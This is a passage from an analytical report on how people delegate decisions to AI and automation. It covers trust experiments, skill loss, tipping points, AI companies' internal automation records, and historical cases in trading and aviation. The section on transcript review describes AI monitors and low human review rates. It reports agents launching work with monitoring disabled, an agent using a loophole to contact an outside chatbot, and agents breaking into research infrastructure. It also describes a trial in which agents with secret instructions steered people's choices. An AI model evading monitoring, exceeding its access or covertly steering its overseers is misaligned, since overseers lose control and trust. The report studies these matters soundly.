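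This contradicts a well-known finding. According to a review of earlier work by Anthis and colleagues, people have abandoned simple algorithms after even minor mistakes, and have judged them more harshly than human advisers who made the same mistakes. The form of the choice may explain some of the difference. A person who decides item by item can respond to an error by delegating slightly less. If she has to choose once between herself and the algorithm for all future items, the same small loss of trust can lead her to make every decision herself. Many workplaces resemble the second case, because an organisation either buys the software or doesn't.

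People are slow to learn from successes as well as from errors. If a hospital installs much better software, its staff might increase their reliance on it gradually over months, simply because they take time to notice the improvement. On a graph of delegation against capability, this delay could look like resistance, or even hysteresis, until the staff's beliefs matched the software's actual capability.

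Impressions also carried over from one task to the next, even though the AI system's accuracy differed considerably between tasks. Participants who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one about 3 points higher. Good grammar advice could therefore lead people to let an AI system book more of their travel than its accuracy at booking justifies. But less than a third of the difference remained after each change of task, so an early impression would fade unless something renewed it. This effect is weaker than the path dependence in the models of skill loss, where a small early difference grows.

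### Attitudes and choices

Surveys on willingness to delegate are much easier to run than these experiments. But besides relying on people's memory and honesty, they can count uses of AI that involve no delegation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that asking a chatbot for background information need not be delegation. A survey that counts people who consult AI about their health would include both someone who acts on the answer unchecked and someone who reads it and calls a doctor.

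Attitudes can also change without a matching change in behaviour within one experiment. Anthis and colleagues asked participants, before and after, how useful they expected AI to be. Errors on easy diagrams lowered these ratings significantly more than errors on hard ones, but the two groups' bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. The bids suggest that the lower ratings had little effect on what participants would pay, which a survey alone would not have shown.

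In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on trust in AI opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Attitude scores like these can help identify who will rely on AI most. They are a poor guide to how many decisions those people will hand over, or to whether they would do so at work, where a manager may already have decided for them.

### Sending an agent to play

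One person's choice to delegate can affect everyone else. Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, using a game that resembles climate negotiations. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses all their remaining units.

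In one version, 90 people in 15 groups had to choose a simple program to play for them. Three programs each gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4 units). Another gave only if the others had given generously in the previous round, and a fifth only if they hadn't. If all six players in a group choose the program that gives 2, the fund reaches exactly 120. If one chooses the program that gives nothing, the fund stops at 100 and the group will probably lose everything, unless someone else has picked the program that gives 4.

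Groups whose members delegated their decisions to programs cooperated more than groups whose members played for themselves. The same was true of 48 people who set their own program's rules, so the short menu of programs doesn't explain the result. A likely reason is that choosing a program commits a player to a policy before the game starts, so she can't stop paying after a disappointing round, as someone playing in person can. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bad first round mattered less when people delegated than when they played for themselves.

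The benefit was smaller when three people played alongside three programs, and people tended to assume that the programs would give less than humans would. This suspicion was probably unfair, because the programs came from groups that had succeeded.

The samples are small, with 8 to 16 groups for each version, and the comparison group of 72 people came from an earlier experiment. The stated group sizes add up to 258 participants, but the paper gives a total of 246.

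Participants in the delegating groups had to delegate, so the game can't measure how willing people are to do so. Han and colleagues report that most participants would rather have played themselves, though this is only a stated preference. Compulsory delegation is arguably closer to an employee's position than free choice is. People can do better as a group by delegating even when they would prefer not to and have no say.

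### Skill when the help is gone

The experiments so far measure what people do while AI is available. Testing the feedback loop between reliance and skill requires a different experiment, in which people work first with AI and then without it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in a Turkish high school, where nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics over four sessions. Some had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a tutor version of the chatbot that gave hints but not answers. After each practice period, the pupils took an exam without any help.

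During practice, the chatbot raised pupils' scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their books, while pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the books-only group. The tutor may have avoided the drop by holding back the answers, but it also gave better help because it had the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

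This supports one link in the loop, since a person who lets AI do the exercises learns less from them. It doesn't support the way Park, Kim and Han use the evidence on pupils. In their formula for the forgetting rate, they treat the 17% deficit as lost skill, but it is a gap between two groups of pupils who were learning new material. The pupils with the chatbot may have learned less without forgetting anything. The equations already include slower learning in the practice term, which shrinks as delegation rises, so counting it again as forgetting would make the loop look stronger than it is.

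The experiment did not test the other half of the loop, because the researchers decided who had the chatbot and pupils did not later choose how much to use it. Four sessions would also be too few to reveal a tipping point.

Airline pilots have long used automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work that automation usually does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and noticing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

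A design like this can't provide the forgetting rate that Park, Kim and Han assign to pilots, because a rate requires measuring the same skill at least twice, and the simulator sessions measured each skill only once. A single number would also obscure the most useful result, that some skills lasted and others didn't. In the case of the patient with the bulging aorta, this suggests that a surgeon might still be able to operate long after she had become unsure when to do so, and a hospital that tested only her manual skill would miss that loss.

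### How large a minority must be

The remaining assumption, that people copy one another, is the one most likely to produce a tipping point. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested it directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Members met in random pairs, saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added a minority who always used a different one.

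Minorities that made up less than a quarter of a group failed to change the name. At about 25%, they succeeded, and most of the other members switched. The experiment can't locate the threshold precisely, because there were ten groups and each newcomer added about four percentage points to the minority's share. But the outcome changed sharply with a small change in the size of the minority.

A simple calculation shows how a minority can change the name a whole group uses. Suppose that in a very large group, each ordinary member uses whichever name her partners used in most of her last five meetings. If 16% of the group always use the new name, ordinary members occasionally meet enough of them to switch for a while, and the new name levels off at about 23% of all choices. If 17% always use it, each temporary switch makes others more likely, and the new name spreads until everyone uses it.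 They would keep using it even if the original 17% left. The threshold falls to about 11% if members remember only three meetings and rises to 24% if they remember eleven.

A critical mass therefore depends on how people choose as well as on how many want change. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, note that estimates from theoretical models range from 10% to 40%. Accounts of real social change vary more widely, from 0.3% for some linguistic and political changes to 30–40% for women in leadership positions. The 25% figure comes from one game and may not apply to a hospital.

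In 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* that groups of language model agents playing the naming game settle on shared names without anyone directing them, and that a committed minority can overturn the choice. The size of the minority needed depended on which name the group already used and which one the minority promoted.

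Flint and colleagues extended this to larger populations, using four fairly small open models. In small groups, the critical mass can vary a lot between runs, because a few chance meetings affect what many agents remember. As the group grows, the critical mass rises or falls, depending on the model and the pair of names, then levels off at a value that agrees with a theory that tracks only the share of agents holding each possible memory. Similarly, the jump in the physics model of mixed groups is sharp only when the group is large. A critical mass measured in a trial with a few dozen agents could therefore be too high or too low for a group of thousands.

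The theory gives these thresholds for three changes of convention in very large populations of agents based on a DeepSeek model. Each numeral stands for a different word.

| Change of convention | Committed share needed | Share needed to change back |
|---|---|---|
| VI to V | 3% | Over 63% |
| V to I | 21% | 29% |
| VIII to II | None | Impossible at any share |

In the first row, 3% of the agents can start a change that only a majority can undo. This hysteresis is more lopsided than in the example of the school parents, where the two apps were equally good, because here the agents collectively lean towards one of the words. Switching to that word is easier than switching away from it. For some pairs of words, a population based on Meta's Llama never settled at all.

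These thresholds are for changing a word, and either word works equally well once everyone uses it. A doctor can benefit from AI advice even if none of her colleagues want it, so she may start using it without a critical mass. Copying matters more when people have to make the same choice, for example when a hospital's departments must share one booking system. Each group in these naming experiments also consisted entirely of people or entirely of AI agents, so the experiments don't show how large a share of AI members would change what a group of people does. However, Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots behaving at random helped people coordinate on a network, so AI members could matter even while they are few.

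No participant in a naming game can give the others an order. But a hospital director can require every department to use the same software without waiting for a quarter of the staff to support it. Half of the surgeons could later want to stop using it and still have to continue because the contract has three years left.

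## Records of AI systems in use

Experiments show how people respond to choices that researchers design, but we need organisations' own records to see what they hand over to AI systems in practice. The companies that build AI publish the most detailed records. These companies are an extreme case, because their agents now do much of the work of developing the next models.

In their report on these companies, Pistillo and colleagues divide that work into execution, review and decision-making. Execution includes writing code and running experiments. Review means checking what the agents did. Decision-making covers choosing research questions and making go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. A company can hand over nearly all of its execution to AI but none of its go/no-go decisions, so a single figure for how much of the work AI does would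 be misleading.

Almost all the figures are self-reported. Each company chooses what to count and when to publish it, and has reasons to look advanced to investors and careful to governments. (Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026.)

### Execution: code, running time and success

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. Pistillo and colleagues report that it had passed 90% by November 2026.

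A widely shared post misread the 80% figure as meaning that four in five of Anthropic's engineers had "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected this, explaining that the figure is a share of code, not of engineers. Claude's share can also rise without people writing less code. If engineers keep writing 100 lines a day while Claude's daily output rises from 3 lines to 400 and then to 900, Claude's share rises from 3% to 80% and then to 90%. The increase from 80% to 90% looks small, but Claude's output more than doubles.

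OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent workday is eight hours of running time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that 3.1 agent workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time, spread over several agents working at once, and that the figure does not measure research output.

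The figure for October was 5.7, but its unit is unclear. Pistillo and colleagues treat it as agent workdays per human workday. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives it per calendar day. If it is per calendar day, a researcher who works five days a week uses about eight agent workdays for each day she works, and use grew 2.6-fold after August instead of 1.8-fold.

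The daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's agents seems to have jumped in the summer of 2026. In an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, the cost is near zero in February, reaches about $50 in April and $150 in June, stays flat into July, and then climbs steeply to about $600 by late August. Willison wondered what had happened in late July. By October the cost was $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

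The cost roughly tripled in the two months from April, then quadrupled over the next two months and again over the two after that. On an ordinary chart, anything that grows by a similar factor each period looks as if it has only just started rising sharply. The flat stretch and the rebound may still have a specific cause, such as the arrival of a new model. But the chart shows usage at list prices, so a more expensive model would raise the line even if researchers gave it no extra work.

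Success rates rose less sharply. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

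OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. The models of skill loss do not include this kind of selective delegation.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's legal, finance and recruiting staff began to do most of their AI work through Codex, its coding agent, around April 2026. These departments switched last, but in much less time than the others. The average lawyer at OpenAI now produces more than 85% of her AI output with Codex. Yet the legal department's total use grew 13-fold between November and June, while research's grew 56-fold. Codex's share of legal's AI output jumped partly because there was little earlier use to displace. The staff also switched from a chatbot to an agent, which need not involve handing over any particular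 decision.

Some of the human support that agents replace is already disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. A researcher who stopped using agents now would find less human help than she had a year ago. This is a small example of how hysteresis could arise without anyone losing a skill.

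### What it means for AI to lead

Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to try to measure who directs the work. Lines of code and hours of running time are poor measures of this. The index uses the AL0 to AL5 scale from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI.

At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, labelled "AI collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4, labelled "AI leads", AI completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise it, redirect it and approve the result. At AL5, AI would find a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and put it into use with no one involved.

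In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

At AL4, the surgeon would ask the software to plan treatment for the patient with the bulging aorta, then review the complete plan. She could still reject it, so she would keep decision authority, but she would no longer make the dozens of smaller choices that went into it. Pistillo and colleagues infer the same about Anthropic's researchers.

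Anthropic derives the index from Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

### How a cut-off can manufacture a jump

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may have been abrupt, but a steady drift could produce the same figures, because the 26% includes only work above a threshold.

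Suppose that each task has some degree of autonomy, that these degrees follow a bell curve, and that AL4 begins at a fixed point on the curve. About two-thirds of tasks then lie within one standard deviation of the average. When 1% of tasks are above the point where AL4 begins, the average is 2.33 standard deviations below it, and when 26% are above, the average is 0.64 below. The average has therefore moved by about 1.7 standard deviations. If the average moved at a constant speed, the index would have looked like this.

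| Month in 2026 | Average task's distance below the AL4 line | Share of tasks at AL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2.33 | 1% |
| March | 2.05 | 2% |
| April | 1.77 | 4% |
| May | 1.48 | 7% |
| June | 1.20 | 11% |
| July | 0.92 | 18% |
| August | 0.64 | 26% |

In this example, the drift is steady but the share accelerates, gaining one percentage point in the first month and eight in the last. Six more months of drift at the same speed would take the share to 85%. If the line had been at the level of the average task in February, the same drift would have raised the share from 50% to 95%.

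The conversion also makes other records easier to compare. OpenAI's success rate on the shorter tasks doubled, while Anthropic's index rose at least 26-fold. On a bell curve, though, these changes are about 0.6 and 1.7 standard deviations, so Anthropic's is less than three times as large as OpenAI's.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that the change at Anthropic was smooth. One way to check is to look at the share of work at AL3 or above. That share was more than 90% in August, and a steady drift implies that it was about a third in February. If the February figure was closer to 80%, much of the work was already just below AL4 and then moved up to it at about the same time, which would be a more genuine jump.

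The position of the AL4 line also depends on the rater. The August figure would have been 17% if a slightly stricter rater had placed the line 0.3 standard deviations higher, and 37% if a slightly more lenient one had placed it 0.3 standard deviations lower. A change of rating model between February and August could therefore account for part of the rise.

The zero at AL5 is no more informative about what comes next. If AL5 is as far beyond AL4 as AL4 is beyond AL3, only about one task in 200 would have reached AL5 by August, and an index built from office messages could easily miss those tasks. With the same spacing and a steady drift, 19% of tasks would be at AL5 six months later. This is not a forecast, because no one knows the real spacing, but it shows that a reading of zero can come only months before a large rise.

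METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's progress with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers, not working alone. That is consistent with most of Anthropic's work being at AL3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check the reasoning.

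### Fifty transcripts a week

AI systems now do nearly all of the safety checking at these companies. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An AI monitor examines every action before it takes effect. That month it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. Another system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which people read about 50.

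Pistillo and colleagues estimate the share of agent activity that people review. Anthropic doesn't publish its total number of transcripts, but it states that the later system flags one or two in every thousand. If that amounts to 100,000 flags a week, the weekly total is 50 to 100 million transcripts, and people review one in every one to two million. For OpenAI, they infer that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 coding sessions reach a person. Their main finding is that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity, which is a cautious bound for both companies.

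These figures cover only dedicated safety review. They don't count a researcher who reads her own agent's results and asks for changes, although AL4 requires that kind of supervision. The figures therefore don't show that the other 99.99% of the work goes unseen.

The share of transcripts that people read can also fall without anyone deciding to review less. If agents produce twice as many transcripts next year and people still read 50 a week, the share halves. People could hardly read enough to reverse this. At six minutes per transcript, reading 1% of 50 million a week would occupy 1,250 people full-time. It matters more that the right 50 reach reviewers and that reviewers notice what is wrong. Companies have tested their AI monitors by planting faults, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review transcripts after the monitors do.

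People still stop agents. In September, an OpenAI agent used a loophole to contact a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. In the stages of the surgeon's example, another AI system now has the veto over each action, while people have a slower veto over the whole run. People's veto depends on the monitor being on, and OpenAI has disclosed cases in which agents launched work with monitoring disabled.

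### The decisions that people have kept

Go/no-go decisions have shifted least from people to AI systems. OpenAI stated in September that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In November, Pistillo and colleagues also found that people still made the consequential go/no-go decisions at the leading companies.

Their summary overstates this evidence by citing the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. People approve the output at AL4, and the index covers research and development work in general, so a quarter of the work could be at AL4 while people make every deployment decision.

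OpenAI's staff used this authority during 2026. On 20 July, after its agents had broken into the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it uses for training and later restored it with restrictions. In August it tightened the rules for its strongest model, Astra. The computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59% within a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. People could still redirect the work with a single decision, although total activity barely changed.

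AI systems have gained more influence over what to research than authority to approve it. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction. According to Infobae, OpenAI researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change, so it can be hard to say whose decision it was.

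In OpenAI's usage data, high-level planning makes up a very small fraction of the text the company's agents produce. That fraction measures length, so it can't show how much decision-making has passed from people to agents. An agent might write 10,000 lines of code to carry out a plan that another agent proposed in one line.

When an agent prepares the options, a person's approval is also weaker evidence that the person made the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agents influenced those choices depends on how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the records are good evidence that people at these companies keep formal authority, but poor evidence of how much real authority they keep.

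### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The best record of how people outside the AI companies supervise agents comes from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default it asks permission before certain actions, but users can set it to approve every action automatically. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience.

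New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in over 40%. The rise was gradual across users as a group. But experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

When automatic approval is on, the agent acts without waiting for approval, and the user can stop a bad step only by interrupting. Part of the increase in interruptions therefore follows directly from the switch. The rest may come from users learning when an agent is likely to go wrong.

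The override rate rose while people were giving the agent more freedom, so an institution that tracked only how often people intervene would wrongly conclude that they were giving it less.

This comparison does not separate learning from selection. People who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to continue, and some of them may have been trusting from the start. Separating the two effects would require following the same users over time and comparing them with new users of the same model. As in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the smooth average may also hide abrupt switches by individual users.

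### Colonoscopies before and after AI

None of these records measure what people can do without AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It is a Polish study of colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Park, Kim and Han took one of their forgetting rates from it.

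At the end of 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the software. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

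The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though statistical uncertainty means it could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the study compared results before and after the software was introduced, with no comparison centres that went without it, so other changes may have contributed. The patients differed between the two periods, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

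When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before it was available. If the patients and workload had stayed the same, the doctors' skill must have fallen so far that even the software couldn't make up for it. It seems more likely that something besides skill also lowered the detection rate, and that the six-point drop overstates the loss of skill.

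The part of the decline due to AI may reflect reduced attention rather than lost skill. A doctor who has the software on Monday but not on Tuesday may look less carefully on Tuesday because she is used to the software pointing things out on the screen. She would recover from this much faster than from a lost skill. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to observe doctors for a further period without the software at all.

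Budzyń and colleagues provide evidence that experienced professionals may become worse at working without AI within months of getting it. A hospital would probably not think to check that soon. They don't test the feedback loop in the models of skill loss, because the date of each examination determined whether the doctors used the software.

### The rest of the economy

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the published rate to about 18%. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

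On the bell-curve conversion, a rise from 18% to 22% is a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations in eight months, compared with 1.7 in six months for Anthropic's index. Anthropic's shift per month was about 16 times as large. The ratio is imprecise because one curve describes businesses and the other describes tasks, but the gap is too wide to come from the position of the line.

Like surveys of individuals, the Census figure includes uses of AI that involve no delegation, such as asking a chatbot to polish an advertisement. It could also stay at 22% while firms that already use AI hand over more and more decisions.

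Anthropic's records of how its customers use Claude come closer to measuring delegation, and they show no steady increase in it. In February 2025, people worked with Claude on the task in 57% of uses and had it carry out the task directly in 43%, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Direct use later became more common than joint work in the Claude app, but by November 2025 joint work was ahead again. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, direct use dominates. People therefore direct the same models more closely in one setting than in another, much as Feng, McDonald and Zhang would expect if people choose a system's autonomy separately from its capability.

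AI companies have handed over some kinds of work faster than others. Agents took over most execution in under two years, and people now review safety only after several automated filters. The share of work that AI leads has grown quickly from almost nothing, but the companies report no formal transfer of go/no-go decisions. Elsewhere, AI adoption is still rising by about half a percentage point a month. None of these records shows a tipping point, because none covers what happens when an organisation gives up its agents and tries to go back. An abrupt transfer would matter most for go/no-go decisions, but the absence of transfers so far doesn't show how close the first one is.

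## Earlier and partial handovers in trading, aviation, driving and medicine

The agents at the leading AI companies are so new that no one has yet tried going back to working without them. People have been handing narrower decisions to machines for much longer in financial trading, aviation, driving and medicine, and some of those handovers have gone wrong or been reversed. For each, we can ask which decision moved, how long it took, and whether there was a sudden step. If there was, we can ask what caused it and whether anyone foresaw it or managed to undo it.

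### Trading programs spread gradually

Banks did most of their euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading on an electronic platform called EBS. Until late 2003, EBS accepted orders only from people at its keyboards. Then it began letting approved computers send orders directly. Banks and funds still chose the strategy, but a program now decided when to trade and at what price.

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2012) uses records from the currency-trading platform EBS that distinguish people's orders from those of programs. By the end of 2007, programs took part in nearly 60% of euro-dollar and dollar-yen trading, and in about 80% of euro-yen trading.

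EBS's written permission set a clear threshold, but the programs' share of trading took four years to climb. They probably spread fastest in euro–yen because they could act faster than people to profit from gaps between exchange rates. If a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs 100 yen, a euro should cost 150 yen. When somebody offers a million euros at 149.9 yen each, a program can buy them, change them into dollars and then into yen, and make 100,000 yen before a person has noticed the gap.

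A later paper, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), gives the share of American futures trading volume that came from programs in each of two successive two-year periods. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a future date.

| Futures on | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 48.5% | 55.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
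| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Shares | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |

The share rose gradually in every group. It rose least where it was already highest, and the 100% limit doesn't fully explain that. Even on the bell-curve conversion used for Anthropic's index, the share rose by 0.35 standard deviations in metals and only 0.07 in currencies.

People may have kept the trades that suited programs least. In the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, programs accounted for 77% of the volume in simple trades but only 32% in spread trades, which combine two or more contracts. The models of skill loss don't allow for a stable division like this. But the programs' share of spread trades was rising too, so the division may not last.

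### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the futures regulator, the CFTC, and the share regulator, the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises. The collapse began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500.

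| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000; the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade 27,000 contracts but keep only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
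| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some shares change hands for a penny, others for $100,000 |
| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund company could choose how much judgement to leave to people. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it used a program that was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and the sale took 20 minutes.

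The 9% rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. In the seconds before the pause, they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Under the rule, their 27,000 trades required the sale of about 2,400 more contracts, but they added lasting demand for only 200.

A five-second pause broke the loop. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose quickly, so the same program had very different effects before and after the pause.

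In share trading, the most abrupt transfer of decisions was from programs to people. Many firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could work out whether the prices were errors, how much the firm might already have lost, and whether some disaster had occurred that they hadn't heard about. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of the shares.

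Each of these firms had a sensible rule for stopping its own system. But when many stopped at once, there was often nobody left to buy, and orders went through at placeholder prices that no one had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the earlier price. Every firm could fall back on human judgement, but together they didn't have enough of it to run the whole market.

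The records from EBS contain a hint of this danger. If programs post half of all offers and accept half, they would by chance be on both sides of a quarter of trades. Chaboud and colleagues found that programs traded with each other less often than they would have by chance, which suggests that they tended to want the same side of a trade. The study found no evidence that programs made exchange rates excessively volatile, but similar programs can do no harm in calm years and still all stop together in a crisis. In the share market, the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) similarly concluded that trading programs had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types might make periods of stress worse.

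### Halts were easier to agree on than limits

The market-wide halts introduced after the crash of 1987 did not trigger on 6 May. Within about two weeks, the SEC was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Under the new rule, all American exchanges would stop trading a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. The SEC approved the rule for S&P 500 companies on 10 June and extended it to the thousand largest companies and some funds in September.

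The exchanges also cancelled the 20,000 extreme trades, but nobody reversed the handover to programs that had made those trades possible. The CFTC proposed broader rules for automated trading in futures in 2015 and withdrew them in 2020 (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). By then programs did more of the trading than ever. After the crash, regulators made it easier to stop the programs for a few minutes, but they let firms decide how to divide decisions between people and programs in the longer term.

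### Why airliners still have two pilots

A long-haul airliner of the early 1950s might carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better radios, navigation computers and automatic engine monitoring took over their work one job at a time, and by the 1980s new airliners needed only the two pilots. Each cut was abrupt on the type of aircraft that introduced it, but airlines kept older aircraft with larger crews in service for decades, so crew sizes across fleets fell much more gradually.

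The next reduction in cockpit crew would leave one pilot at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has studied having one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests, and having only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA required the first arrangement to be at least as safe as current practice.

The research did not meet that standard. In June 2025 the agency concluded that it could not sufficiently show that one pilot was as safe as two in current cockpits, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the main problems were that a lone pilot might fall ill, get tired or doze off, and would have no colleague to check her actions.

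These are mostly problems with the pilot's availability, and solving them takes very capable automation. Suppose a pilot becomes unable to fly on one flight in a million. In 30 million flights with one pilot each, that would happen about 30 times, and each time the aircraft would have to land with nobody flying it. With two pilots who fall ill independently, it would happen once in a trillion flights, though the real rate would be higher because the same fumes or meal can affect both. In this respect, the automation needed to go from two pilots to one is almost as capable as that needed to go from one to none, and far more capable than what replaced the navigator.

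Before it reconsiders single-pilot operations, EASA wants cockpits that can manage the pilot's workload, monitor her health, recognise security threats and provide autonomous backups, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. A lone pilot would also have nobody to catch lapses in the mental skills that pilots struggled with in the 747 simulator.

The finding applies only to current cockpits, however, and the agency has paused its work on new rules without rejecting the idea. According to AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025), Airbus is expected to continue its research, and the pause followed strong opposition from pilots' unions. It is hard to tell how much the unions influenced the decision, because the safety evidence also supported a pause. If a future cockpit is found safe enough, the rules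 could change in a day, but airlines would still have to buy the aircraft.

### Taking the driver out of the taxi

During testing, a driverless taxi usually carries a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can overrule the software by taking over. When the company removes her, the software acts alone, though it may be exactly the same software as the day before.

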